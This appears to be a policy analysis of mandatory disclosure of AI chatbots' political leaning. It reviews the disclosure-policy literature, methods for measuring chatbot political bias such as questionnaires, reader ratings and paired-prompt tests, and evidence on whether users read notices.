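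When asked what should replace disclosure, Ben-Shahar replies that dropping something that doesn't work loses little. He says lawmakers should first decide which problems need regulation, and then look for a response that would help. Applied to AI models' political leanings, this approach could lead lawmakers to do nothing.

The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure*, a reply to the book, argues that Ben-Shahar and Schneider overreach and ignore many cases in which disclosure does seem to work. The criticism is fair when applied to their more sweeping statements, such as "If disclosure could work, it would be working now." Past failures don't rule out success for a short notice that bears on an easy decision. Their case is also mostly about the effect on readers, but a company might change its model because of a published number that hardly any of its customers ever see.

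### Disclosure works on companies and go-betweens

Fung, Graham and Weil (2007), in *Full Disclosure*, examined eighteen disclosure policies, fifteen of them American and three international. They began as sceptics and ended up as what they call pragmatists, because some of the policies had failed expensively while others had clearly worked. Their explanation centres on an "action cycle":

1. A company publishes a fact about its product.
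2. Users take in the fact and change what they do.
3. The company notices the change and works out the reason for it.
4. The company improves the product.

Most discussion of political notices stops at the second step. Fung and colleagues argue that a policy is effective only if the company's response serves the policy's purpose. They distinguish policies that change nothing from policies that change behaviour in the wrong way. For example, a shopper might read a nutrition label, switch to cookies with less fat and sugar, and then eat so many more that the health benefit disappears.

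The chatbot equivalent could be a conservative who reads that a model leans left and switches to one that leans right. Burtell and Mahmood would presumably count this as a success because the customer made an informed choice, but someone who wants voters to hear both sides would count it as a failure. Anyone studying disclosure will have to pick one of these goals before judging whether a notice worked, and proposals for political notices seldom specify one.

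People are more likely to use information that fits the way they already make decisions. Fung and colleagues call information "embedded" when it has become part of people's routines. To become embedded, it has to help people get something they want, reach them at the right time and place in a convenient format, and make sense to them. Los Angeles restaurants display a hygiene grade of A, B or C at the entrance, where diners decide whether to go in. A public register of chatbot scores would not reach users when and where they make their decisions.

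A notice beside the answer avoids that problem, but the chatbot user already has the answer and must decide how much of it to believe, whereas the diner can still walk away. Fung and colleagues describe how the colour-coded terrorism alerts that the US government introduced in 2002 left people unsure what to do, because the alerts suggested no clear action. A notice saying "This assistant leans left" might have the same effect unless it also suggested an action, such as asking for the landlords' case.

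Disclosure can have an effect even if users don't read it. Few mortgage applicants looked at the lending data that US banks had to publish, but community groups used the data to press banks over discrimination. Journalists and campaigners could do something similar with political test results. Weil, Graham and Fung warn in *Targeting Transparency* (2013) that such go-betweens may have their own aims. This matters especially in politics, where many of the people most eager to publicise a chatbot's score would be trying to help a party.

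Companies may also act before anyone complains. Managers who expect bad publicity have a reason to fix a problem before the figures come out, and sometimes the duty to report is enough to make them pay attention. When chief executives had to sign their companies' reports on toxic pollution, some said they focused on the total for the first time. An AI company that has never run a paired-prompt test might likewise discover a leaning that nobody there intended, and a change to the system prompt could reduce it before any user read the result.

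This is probably the best argument for a mandate, because it doesn't depend on users reading anything, but it depends heavily on the choice of measure. The pollution reports counted pounds of chemicals. Journalists treated the totals as a ranking of danger, even though a small amount of one substance can be worse than a large amount of another. Companies had a reason to cut pounds instead of risk. Fung and colleagues also describe companies that reduced pollution only on paper, by changing how they estimated it. If a political test measured which side got the fuller answer, a company could make its answers equally long and leave the slant in their wording.

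*Full Disclosure* lists six conditions under which disclosure tends to work, and political leaning seems to meet four of them reasonably well. Users lack information that companies could supply, a short sentence can communicate a basic result, and companies can change their models. Society can also tolerate varied results, with chatbots leaning in different directions. Congress banned leaded petrol, by contrast, because it did not want some communities to remain exposed to more lead than others.

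The two remaining conditions are more doubtful. Users must be willing and able to improve their choices, and people who like a model's politics may not want to correct for them. People must also broadly agree on how to measure improvement. Fung and colleagues point to schools, where parents, teachers and officials disagree about whether test scores measure quality, which makes the ratings less credible. People are at least as likely to disagree about where the political centre lies. Weil and colleagues advise governments to look for another approach when no agreed measure exists.

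### Only outside testing gives information worth having

A company that must publish its model's political leaning has an interest in the result and usually controls the test. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) raise this objection to algorithmic audits in general. An audit examines a system against a stated standard and is done by someone other than the team that built it, but they object that most proposed laws rely on audits that the company commissions, pays for and controls.

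That control can distort the result. Internal auditors may choose concerns that are easy to measure and fix, and management can withhold awkward findings. Raji and colleagues cite Google's dismissal of researchers who had criticised large language models, and reports that Facebook suppressed internal warnings about bias and misinformation. In a political test, a company could choose topics on which its model does well, keep running different tests until one gave a good score, or publish only the average, all without releasing a false figure.

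Hiring a consultant doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because a consultant who wants more work has a reason to please the client. The alternative is independent evaluation, in which outsiders run the tests and the provider neither pays nor selects them. Journalists, academics and campaign groups have exposed many of the known failures of algorithms this way. Raji and colleagues note that such work often doesn't meet the formal definition of "audit".

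Being an outsider isn't enough either. The US government's own testing programme for facial recognition went years without measuring differences between demographic groups, until an outside project drew attention to them. Raji and colleagues therefore want several kinds of outsiders involved, and they borrow a set of design questions from older audit systems:

- who decides which products to examine, and what the examination covers;
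- who chooses and pays the auditor;
- what data and systems the auditor can see;
- what standards the auditor must follow;
- what has to happen afterwards, including whether the findings become public.

Lack of access is less of an obstacle to studying political leaning than to studying most of the systems they discuss. An outsider cannot easily inspect the software that screens job applicants, but anyone can ask a chatbot about rent control. Outsiders still lack the system prompt, the company's unpublished tests and the answers real users get after months of personal history.

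The lack of a standard is a bigger obstacle. An auditor can check organic food against a federal definition, but there is no accepted definition of a politically neutral answer. Auditors could instead hold a company to its own promises. If the company had to publish a specification, as Burtell and Mahmood propose, an outsider could test whether the model gives both sides of the rent-control debate when its specification requires it to. The mandate would thus give auditors a standard to apply, and the public would have a reason to believe the company because someone had checked its claims. This would not catch a company whose specification was vague, or one that openly promised a partisan model and delivered it.

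Companies can also misuse good outside work. Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, advertised its product as "100% accurate" across demographic groups, based on a method it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union, while facing lawsuits over how it collected its photographs. A chatbot company could advertise a balanced score on one respected test without mentioning topics the test left out.

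### Where the evidence has to decide

These views are more compatible than their supporters make them sound. Users could ignore a notice while the company changed its model to improve the score. Researchers would then reach opposite conclusions about whether disclosure had worked, depending on whether they surveyed only users or tested only the models.

The four views differ more sharply on go-betweens. Ben-Shahar argues that go-betweens mostly replace mandates and don't need them, and Purnell and Thierer say much the same about reviewers. But the community groups that Fung and colleagues describe used figures that banks had to report. For chatbots, each side is right about a different kind of information. A newspaper can measure a model's answers without the company's help, so a mandate to publish test scores may add little. It can't see a system prompt or an instruction given during training,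 so a mandate to disclose those could add a good deal.

The table gives the predictions that follow most naturally from each position. Some are inferences, since few of these writers discuss political notices directly. The notice rate is the share of users who see and take in a disclosure.

| | Disclosure informs users | Disclosure fails | Disclosure works on companies and go-betweens | Only outside testing is worth having |
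|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Company tests capture a leaning well enough to warn people | Most users could not apply even a good measure | A measure works only if people across politics accept it | Company tests flatter the company, and outsiders get different results |
| Notice rate | High, if the notice is prominent | Low in daily use, even after good laboratory results | Low for registers and documents, higher for a simple notice at the moment of decision | No clear prediction |
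| User response | People switch models or discount in the right direction | People do nothing, or correct wrongly | Few react directly, and more react after go-betweens publicise the result | People react more to outsiders' findings than to a company's statement |
| Provider response | Companies follow the choices of informed customers | Companies add the text and change little else | Companies change their models early, and some game the measure | Changes are cosmetic unless outsiders can check them |
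| Trust in the chatbot and the notice | Trust in the chatbot falls on topics where it leans | Trust barely moves, or moves for the wrong reasons | People believe a rating if they trust the body behind it | People have good reason to believe only testers whom the company neither pays nor selects |

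## Can political leaning be measured well enough to disclose?

Researchers have shown in several ways that most leading chatbots lean somewhat left by American standards, but they can't yet produce a score precise enough to justify a label like "−2 on a scale from −10 to +10". Their methods measure different things, so a model can look balanced on one and slanted on another.

### Political questionnaires

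The oldest method is to give a model a political test written for people. A researcher pastes in a statement, such as "The government should limit rent increases", and asks the model to choose an answer on a scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". Each answer adds points towards the left or the right, and the total places the model on the test's political scale.

In 2024 David Rozado gave eleven tests of political leaning to 24 language models, and most came out left of centre, according to *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026). Promptfoo, a company that makes tools for testing models, measured models' leanings with 2,500 political statements in 2025. Every model scored left of centre, with Claude Opus 4 closest to neutral.

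Questionnaires are easy to run and show which way a model leans, which is the information a directional notice needs. But Rozado wrote in a 2025 report for the Manhattan Institute that forced-choice questions don't reflect how people typically use chatbots, and that bias probably shows up in subtler ways in long answers. The report combined four methods, one of which compared the models' wording with that of Republican and Democratic members of Congress.

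A political quiz also can't score a model that refuses every question, even if the essays it writes for users lean heavily one way. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* found that Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly refused to answer questions on two political quizzes. *PoliticsBench* (2026) quotes an instruction from xAI that lets its model ignore the answer format a user demands on subjective political questions.

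### Ratings by readers

Researchers can measure perceived slant directly by asking ordinary people to judge a model's answers. Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, describes one such study by Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies. About 10,000 Americans then compared anonymous answers head to head and made 180,126 judgements of their slant, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025).

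On 18 of the 30 questions, readers saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans perceived a slant in all eight companies' models, and Democrats perceived one in seven companies' models. Readers perceived the strongest slant in OpenAI's models. It was four times that of Google's models, whose average rating was statistically indistinguishable from neutral. Readers rated xAI's models the second most left-leaning, although the company promotes them as unbiased.

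One answer about the death penalty shows what readers react to. A model from the Chinese company Alibaba wrote that abolition "promotes fairness" and didn't mention victims' families or that executions might deter crime. Readers rated the answer as left-leaning.

Hall accepts that readers' judgments are an imperfect measure, because readers may see a factually wrong answer as neutral or a correct one as biased. Readers also respond to tone. When the researchers instructed models to be neutral, the answers contained more words such as "complex" and "careful", and readers saw less slant. In Harrison's example, the neutral answer also gave strong arguments from both sides. But a company might improve its rating by adding cautious words without the arguments.

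Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, instead asked readers whether they approved of an answer. The researchers took 200 questions from Reddit posts, ten on each of 20 issues, and collected answers from five models. Each of 7,434 Americans stated a position on four of the issues and rated one answer on each, without knowing which model had written it. The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. By this measure, a model leans liberal if people on the liberal side of an issue approve of its answers more than people on the conservative side do.

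GPT 5.4 had the widest gap, with average approval of 0.72 on the liberal side and 0.60 on the conservative side. Llama Maverick, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6 leaned the same way by smaller margins, and Grok 4.1 was almost level. The researchers also had GPT 5.4 deliberately argue the liberal side, and those answers scored 0.75 and 0.47. The gap for its ordinary answers was more than two-fifths as wide.

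The averages hide exceptions that matter for a label. On school vouchers, and on whether the First Amendment should protect hate speech, most of the models' ordinary answers pleased the conservative side more. A reader who saw "leans left" and adjusted for it on vouchers would adjust in the wrong direction. Grok's average was near zero because its liberal-leaning answers on issues such as abortion offset its conservative-leaning answers on issues such as deportation. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found the same kind of offsetting across 43 models.

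### Matched requests

Anthropic's November 2025 paired-prompt test has 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, and the tasks range from persuasive essays to jokes. A second model grades whether the two answers in each pair match in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. A pair with three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would get a low score.

On Anthropic's measure of even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, differences that Anthropic considers too small to matter. GPT-5 scored 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%. Anthropic also counted how often answers acknowledged the opposing view. Opus 4.1 did so in 46% of its answers and Sonnet 4.5 in 35%, so they differed clearly on another reasonable measure of balance despite having nearly the same even-handedness score.

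These percentages don't show which side a model favours. A model that gave the left the better answer in a third of the pairs would score the same as one that favoured the right equally often. The result could support a generic notice, but not one stating which way the model leans. This would be easy to fix by having the grader record which side got the better answer. The grader in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) scores each pair from 0 to 2 for bias and marks the bias as left, right or neither.

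It is harder to know whether the grader is right. Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and checked it against GPT-5, which agreed with its even-handedness grades 92% of the time. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other only 85% of the time, but two models can agree more often than people do and still both be wrong. According to the Hoover Institution's summary of the Westwood study, models are poor at telling whether a person would see another model's answer as biased.

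Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two graders disagreed most about Llama 4. GPT-5, one of the graders, sometimes passed a pair of answers in which one sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. A user who asked for a speech against rent control and got a polite paragraph about how divisive the subject is would probably not consider that equal treatment.

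The newest scores from this test are in Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 scored within about a percentage point of one another on even-handedness. Sonnet 5 acknowledged opposing views nearly twice as often as Sonnet 4.6 and refused 4.7% of requests, the lowest rate of the three.

### Scoring several kinds of bias

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test that grades single answers instead of pairs. It has about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with five versions of each question, from charged liberal through neutral to charged conservative. The neutral question about the US border asks what role it plays in security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests. The charged conservative version begins "Our country is being invaded". A grading model then looks for five faults:

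- dismissing the user's political view;
- amplifying the user's political view;
- presenting a political opinion as the model's own;
- covering one side more fully when the user hasn't asked for that;
- refusing a political question without good reason.

The grader combines these into a score from 0 to 1, where lower is better. OpenAI's older models did worst, with 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. A score like 0.1 is hard to interpret because even the reference answers OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity don't score zero. The score also doesn't show whether a model leans left or right, though the breakdown into five faults helps engineers see what to fix. The test leaves out answers that use web search, where a slant could come from the choice of sources.

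OpenAI applied the same grader to real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that less than 0.01% of responses showed any sign of political bias. Most of that traffic has nothing to do with politics, which lowers the figure. If political conversations make up 0.5% of ChatGPT traffic, as in the lower estimate for Claude, up to 2% of political answers could be biased. If they make up 5.75%, as in the Claude estimate using Anthropic's broader definition of political use, the limit would be under 0.2%. Both rates are low, but OpenAI's published figure doesn't give the rate for political answers, which is the one users need.

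### Separating opinions from respect for evidence

A model could favour one side because the evidence does. Rozado and the psychologist Philip Tetlock try to deal with this in *An Integrative Framework for Auditing Political Preferences and Truth-Seeking in AI Systems*, a proposal on the funding site Manifund. They want two scores for each model. "Viewpoint preference" (VP) measures how strongly it favours some views, people or institutions. "Epistemic integrity" (EI) measures how well it handles evidence, including whether it recalls facts correctly, tests claims fairly and makes well-calibrated forecasts. They combine the two into a measure of ideological bias (IB):

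IB = VP × (1 − EI)

Suppose both scores run from 0 to 1. A model with a strong preference (0.5) but excellent integrity (0.9) gets a bias score of 0.5 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.05. A model with a slight preference (0.1) and poor integrity (0.4) gets 0.1 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.06. The second model counts as more biased, although its preference is only a fifth as strong.

Adjusting a model's bias score for its integrity makes sense for factual claims, but less sense for rent control. A model could report every study correctly and still recommend a rent cap because it gives more weight to current tenants than to newcomers looking for a flat. Its perfect integrity would bring its bias score to zero, and a label based on that score would hide the preference a user most needs to know about. Publishing separate scores for leaning and integrity would avoid this.

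Rozado and Tetlock measure integrity with "turnabout tests", which keep the evidence the same and swap the politics. In one set of experiments, thirty models judged mathematical proofs, computer code, CVs and other material whose author was described as left-wing or right-wing. Rozado reported in a later update that the average tilt towards left-wing authors was modest and shrank in more capable models. When the evidence was itself political, such as news articles or data on whether a policy had worked, the tilt towards the left was larger, and more capable models did no better. Telling the models to ignore political cues reduced the tilt but didn't remove it.

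A commenter in *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias?*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, wanted a test of whether a model follows evidence equally well whether the evidence favours the left or the right. Users would be less likely to notice uneven treatment of evidence themselves, which is a good reason to measure it.

*Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) objects that ignoring who made a claim is itself a policy about how to reason. The objection has very little force for a mathematical proof but some force for political evidence, because a lobby group's record can be a good reason to read its study more sceptically.

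### One model, two labels

A hypothetical model answers a questionnaire of 20 statements about housing, picking the left-wing answer on 14 and the right-wing answer on 6. Counting each left-wing answer as −1 and each right-wing answer as +1 gives a total of −8, or an average of −0.4. On a scale from −10 to +10, that becomes −4, and the label is "leans left".

A tester could also give the same model 20 matched pairs of requests, one for a speech in favour of rent control and one for a speech against it. If the model writes equally good speeches in 19 of the 20 pairs, it scores 95% for even-handedness and is labelled "balanced".

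The labels "balanced" and "leans left" are both accurate, but each suits a different user. Someone who presses for a yes or no on whether a city should adopt rent control will probably get a left-leaning answer, which the "balanced" label wouldn't have warned them about. A landlord who needs help with a speech will get good help, but the "leans left" label might have discouraged them from asking.

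Assessments of OpenAI's models have also differed. In October 2025, the company reported little or no bias on neutral and slightly slanted questions. By May 2026, Stray and colleagues had found that GPT 5.4 leaned further towards liberals than the other four models they tested. The change in model version may explain part of the difference. The methods also differed, because OpenAI's grader checked answers against the company's own standard of objectivity, while Stray and colleagues asked people on both sides of each issue what they thought.

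### What changes the result

How people phrase a question affects the answer they get. Stray and colleagues found significantly lower approval for answers to charged questions than to neutral ones. OpenAI found moderate bias on emotionally charged prompts, and strongly charged liberal prompts had the largest effect. A test that uses only calm questions will therefore tend to make a model look better than it does when angry people use it. Most tests also stop after one reply. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) points out that real users push back, argue their own side and press the model for a definite answer, and it proposes a test that simulates this behavior.

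The language of the prompt can matter even more. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models on 24 mostly international issues, such as Kashmir and the war in Ukraine, with several prompting strategies. A model's stance stayed the same in 118 of the 216 combinations of model and issue, which the paper calls substantial consistency, and changed in the other 45%. Switching the language of the prompt was the most effective way to change a stance, so a score from English prompts may be wrong for a voter in Texas who asks the same question in Spanish.

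Chatbots also adapt to the user's politics, as Batista warned they might. *AI Pandering* (2026) tested ChatGPT and Grok with AI-simulated users of different politics, who discussed immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety without stating their ideology. Both chatbots adapted their answers to the politics they inferred. A test that averages across all users could therefore score a model as neutral even if it leans left with left-wing users and right with right-wing ones.

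System prompts complicate comparisons between companies because, according to Anthropic, they can appreciably change a model's even-handedness. In its 2025 test, Anthropic included system prompts only where they were public, so it ran Claude, Grok and Llama with theirs but GPT-5 and Gemini without one. GPT-5's score of 89% may therefore be too low or too high for the ChatGPT that people use. Claude's score with Anthropic's system prompt may also not apply to apps that other businesses build on Claude.

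Updates to the model or the test can also change scores. For the Sonnet 5 card, Anthropic changed how its software handled answers in unusual formats, and the scores of older, unchanged models moved slightly. Anthropic left Claude Fable 5 out of the comparison because it hadn't rerun that model on the new software. A public register would need a rule for such cases, or a company could appear to improve only because the test had changed.

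### Where to put the centre

Scoring a model as left or right requires a zero point. A regulator could use the median voter, the person with half the electorate on either side. Surveys can locate that voter roughly, and most people understand the idea. But the median moves over time and differs between countries, so an answer on rent control that is centrist in Berlin might look left-wing in Houston. Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* raises the more basic objection that moderate opinions are political positions too. A model that recommended a modest rent cap to everyone would be pushing a policy even if it matched the median voter exactly.

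For factual questions, expert consensus is a better standard than neutrality between opposing views, which, as Rozado and Tetlock note, does not guarantee truth when one of the views is that the Earth is flat. An economist can estimate how many flats landlords would sell under rent control, but economics cannot settle how much a sitting tenant's security is worth compared with a newcomer's higher rent. Other questions, as Sayyed pointed out, have no single best answer. In *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026), the law firm ZwillGen asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to name the three most influential Americans of the twentieth century. All three put Franklin Roosevelt first, but their lists differed after that.

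The remaining candidate is equal treatment of both sides, which avoids having to find a midpoint between them. Stray and colleagues define it exactly. They first discard any answer if another would please one side more without pleasing the other less. From the rest, they choose the answer with the smallest difference in approval between the sides. The first step rules out a refusal that annoys everyone equally, which would pass a simple test for slant.

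The researchers also tested answers with one short paragraph for each side and a closing line about trade-offs. These scored 0.68 with conservatives and 0.69 with liberals, and came closest to the definition of neutral on 60% of the issues. The similar scores are evidence that the gaps for other answers don't arise mainly because conservatives trust AI less and mark down whatever it writes, since that should have produced a gap for the balanced answers too.

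Someone still has to decide which views count as sides. One participant rejected a balanced answer on school vouchers because "There are not two sides of this coin". On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced answer than for one that argued their side, and the researchers attributed large drops like this to people who objected to the other side appearing at all. Fisher, Appel and colleagues conclude in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) that true neutrality is neither feasible nor always desirable, and that developers should aim to approximate it.

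Testers can record what a model's responses contain before judging them. *Polistemics* (2026) tests how models handle the positions of German parties. Its graders answer only yes-or-no questions, such as whether a response praises a party's stance, adds charged language or presents the party's views as facts. The researchers apply a scoring rule afterwards, so people who disagree with the rule can apply their own to the same record.

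Rough political scores can be compared across models without agreement on where the centre is. If a regulator puts the centre three points too far to the right, every model's score shifts by three points and the distances between the models stay the same. A register could therefore still show users that one chatbot's answers lean further left than another's, provided that every model takes the same test under the same conditions. A notice could also say "This assistant's answers leaned further left than most of its competitors' answers", but it would need an agreed centre to say "this assistant leans left".

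### When a score would be good enough for a label

A score is probably fit for a label if different methods agree on it, if it stays about the same after routine updates, and if it predicts what readers see in the answers. The evidence is strongest that the methods agree, at least on which way models lean. Questionnaires, readers' ratings and approval scores all place most of the leading models on the left. The table compares two of these methods by company.

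| Company | Even-handedness score, Anthropic's test (November 2025) | Extra approval from the liberal side, Stray and colleagues (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 97% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0.07 (Gemini 3 Flash) |
| xAI | 96% (Grok 4) | 0.01 (Grok 4.1) |
| Anthropic | 94% and 95% (Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1) | 0.06 (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| OpenAI | 89% (GPT-5) | 0.12 (GPT 5.4) |
| Meta | 66% (Llama 4 Maverick) | 0.10 (Llama Maverick) |

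Google, xAI and Anthropic rank above OpenAI and Meta both times. That is encouraging, though with five companies such a match would happen by chance one time in ten. The finer rankings differ between the two. Llama is far behind GPT-5 in the first column and slightly ahead of GPT 5.4 in the second. xAI does well in both, but readers in the 2025 study rated its models as having the strongest left-wing slant after OpenAI's.

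The most consistent finding is that OpenAI's models had the strongest left-wing slant in both studies of readers. *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Hindi, 2026) reports that a Washington Post test also found ChatGPT giving left-leaning arguments most often, while Gemini gave both left- and right-leaning arguments. This evidence could support a label with two or three broad bands, but not a 21-point scale.

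Scores within a company seem more stable than the pace of releases might suggest, since the three Claude models in the 2026 system card had almost the same even-handedness score. But OpenAI's 30% improvement shows that a new generation can make an old label wrong. Studies of readers have trouble keeping up with new releases. The paper by Stray and colleagues came out in May 2026 with results for Claude Opus 4.6, and by June Anthropic was reporting on Opus 4.8. Hall considered surveys on the scale of the 2025 study too expensive to run regularly.

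Automated tests are fast enough, but nobody has shown that their scores predict how slanted people find the same model. The comparison in the table mostly involves different model versions. Checking this would be fairly simple because Anthropic has published its test, and Stray and colleagues have published their prompts, answers and ratings. A researcher could give one version of each model both sets of prompts in the same week, have the automated grader score the answers, and ask people on both political sides to rate them. If the scores matched people's ratings issue by issue, a regulator could rely on the automated test between occasional surveys. If they matched only on average, the label would be least reliable for someone asking about a single issue, such as rent control.

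## Would users notice and read the disclosure?

Almost nobody would open a document about a model's political leaning, judging by how people treat privacy policies and software licences. Many more would probably read one sentence beside an answer, because it would take no more than the few seconds people already spend on text they want to get past. It is hard to say how many more, since the evidence comes mainly from websites and software installers, not chatbots.

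### Documents that users have to open

McDonald and Cranor (2008), in *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies*, collected the policies of 75 popular websites and found a median length of 2,514 words, which takes ten minutes to read at 250 words a minute. They estimated that an American internet user visited 1,462 different sites a year, so reading each site's policy once would take 244 hours, or about 40 minutes a day. They put the cost to the country at $781 billion. Even when skimming, people took about six minutes to find a single fact in a policy. Cranor, who studies privacy policies for a living, later said that even she did not spend 244 hours a year reading them (Tkacik, 2017, *Cranor stresses the need to test privacy policies*).

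The total reading time would be much shorter for chatbots, because most people use only a few. Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026), in *Who Controls the Conversation?*, collected system prompts in mid-2025. The nine in their collection that Anthropic had published averaged 11,714 characters, roughly 2,000 words or eight minutes of reading. A user could manage that once, but instructions can change often. In July 2025, xAI changed those for its Grok chatbot three times within a week, adding and removing lines about politically incorrect claims, so anyone who wanted to keep up would have had to check them repeatedly.

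Very few people open a document, even when it is short and easy to reach. *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2014) tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in every 1,000 shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read only a small part of it. This is strong evidence because the visitors were shopping as usual, not taking part in an experiment about reading.

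If chatbot users opened a document about political leaning at the higher of those rates, and half of the remaining readers dropped out at each of three later steps (understanding, believing and acting), about one user in 4,000 would act differently. *The No-Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law* (2014) recounts how PC Pitstop tested its customers' attention by hiding a $1,000 prize offer in its software licence, which nobody claimed for four months.

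The best-known experiment on unread terms, reported in Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch's *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, used a fake social network called NameDrop. Its terms of service required users to hand over their first-born child as payment and allowed NameDrop to share data with the US National Security Agency. Of the 543 students who took part, 98% missed these clauses. The students could skip the privacy policy with one click, and 74% did. They could not skip the terms, which would have taken 16 minutes to read, but half of them spent 14 seconds or less on that page.

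In *Older Adults and "the Biggest Lie on the Internet"*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2022) repeated the test with 500 Americans aged 50 and over, who tend to express more concern about privacy. The results were similar. 77.6% skipped the privacy policy, and 83.4% accepted terms that required them to give up a kidney or another "redundant organ".

These acceptance rates probably exaggerate how little people read. NameDrop told the older participants that they could delete their accounts after reviewing the site, so someone who saw the kidney clause could have clicked "agree" without taking it seriously. The reading times are stronger evidence, because nobody can read a 16-minute text in 14 seconds.

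### Text that is already on the screen

Many more people look at a text when they don't have to click to see it. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch describe a 2013 experiment in which some participants got a checkbox with a link to a privacy statement, and almost 80% of them ticked the box without opening the link. Others saw the whole 451-word statement on the page and spent close to a minute looking at it, about half the time a full reading would take.

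Most people don't read a long text even when it is displayed to them. MeasuringU's *Do Users Read License Agreements?* examined records from about 2,500 people installing consumer software, who had to pass through a screen showing the licence. The median time on that screen was six seconds. That is too short to read a licence, but at 250 words a minute it is enough to read 25 words, and a disclosure such as "In tests, this assistant's answers on housing policy leaned left" has only ten. However, some of those six seconds will go on finding the button, and a chatbot user who has just received a long answer about rent control will be more interested in the answer than in the notice.

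The strongest evidence for better-designed notices is the Behavioural Insights Team's *Improving consumer comprehension of online contractual terms and privacy policies* (2019). The team ran six online experiments for the UK government with 7,953 people. In one, participants bought a T-shirt from an invented shop, then answered eight questions about its terms. Those who had to click a link to see the terms averaged 3.4 correct answers. Putting the full terms in a scrolling box on the page raised the score by 26%, and a summary of four key terms in question-and-answer form raised it by 36%. The summary mostly improved answers about the terms it mentioned.

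In another experiment, adding a "5 min read" tag and a sentence saying the same thing to the invitation to read a shop's privacy policy raised the share of people who opened the policy from 16% to 33%. Perhaps people had expected it to take longer. A provider could easily do the same by telling users that a summary of its political tests takes one minute to read.

However, these participants had an unusual reason to read. The team had told them that questions would follow and paid them about 10p for each correct answer. Even so, 84% of the people who saw the ordinary invitation didn't open the policy. The results therefore show how much good design helps people who have some reason to pay attention, and such people may be a small share of chatbot users.

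### Simpler wording for people who don't care

Ben-Shahar, the leading critic of disclosure mandates, tested simpler notices on people who were not paid to understand them. For *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures*, Ben-Shahar and Chilton (2016) hired a market research firm to run a survey about risky sexual behaviour, a subject on which most people would want privacy. The University of Chicago Law School's *Bringing Data to the Privacy Debate* describes the set-up. The survey was presented as part of an effort to develop treatments for sexually transmitted diseases. Each respondent saw one of six versions of the same privacy policy, ranging from ordinary legal text to a version that followed all the standard advice on clear titles, concrete examples and readable type. A control group saw a blank screen.

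The policy was deliberately alarming. It said the researchers would sell the data, give it to insurance companies and not keep it secure. The format made little or no difference to what people understood or how much they revealed about their sex lives. People even said they were pleased with the policy, including those who had seen only the blank screen.

Ben-Shahar had already published a book arguing that disclosure fails, so he and Chilton circulated a draft of their paper before collecting any data, to make it harder to accuse them of fitting the analysis to the result. Ben-Shahar told Congress in *The Failure of Transparency* (2017) that a short warning box modelled on the Nutrition Facts label did no better than the cluttered version of the disclosure.

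The British and American results are consistent if simplifying a text helps people who are already trying to understand it but doesn't prompt others to try. If so, a clearer label about a chatbot's politics would be most useful to people who already wonder about them, such as an undecided voter researching a ballot measure. It would do little for a student rushing to finish an essay on rent control.

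Even users who read a disclosure closely may not be influenced by how it is worded. In another experiment described in the law school's account, Lior Strahilevitz and Matthew Kugler showed 1,441 Americans excerpts from Google's and Facebook's privacy policies. Some read vague wording about the scanning of emails or faces, and others read explicit wording. Both groups appeared to read closely, yet they came away with the same view of what they had agreed to. Strahilevitz attributed this to ordinary people relying more on their experience and existing beliefs than on the exact words. Replacing "may reflect some viewpoints" with "leaned left in 140 of 1,000 tests" might therefore make no difference to what users believe.

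### Privacy labels and forced choices

Apple's App Store puts a short privacy label on each app's page, where people can see it when deciding whether to download the app. That is the right time for a disclosure, and the labels make apps easier to compare than their privacy policies do. But developers describe their own data practices, so even a clear and prominent label can be wrong. A political label on a chatbot's download page would have the same weakness if the provider chose the test and reported the result. It would also miss everyone who had already installed the app.

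People can ignore a notice and carry on as before, but they have to answer Apple's tracking prompt. Since 2021, iPhone apps have had to ask permission before tracking a person's activity across other companies' apps and websites. The prompt has two buttons, "Ask App Not to Track" and "Allow", and the user has to press one to continue. If the user refuses, the phone withholds its advertising identifier from the app, so the user doesn't have to remember anything or adjust for it later.

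Apple's prompt lets people refuse and keep using the app, which matters more here than making them click. An "I agree" button also forces a click, but Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch cite a 2012 analysis in which such buttons did not make people more likely to read the terms. Refusing the terms means giving up the service, so people have little reason to find out what they are agreeing to.

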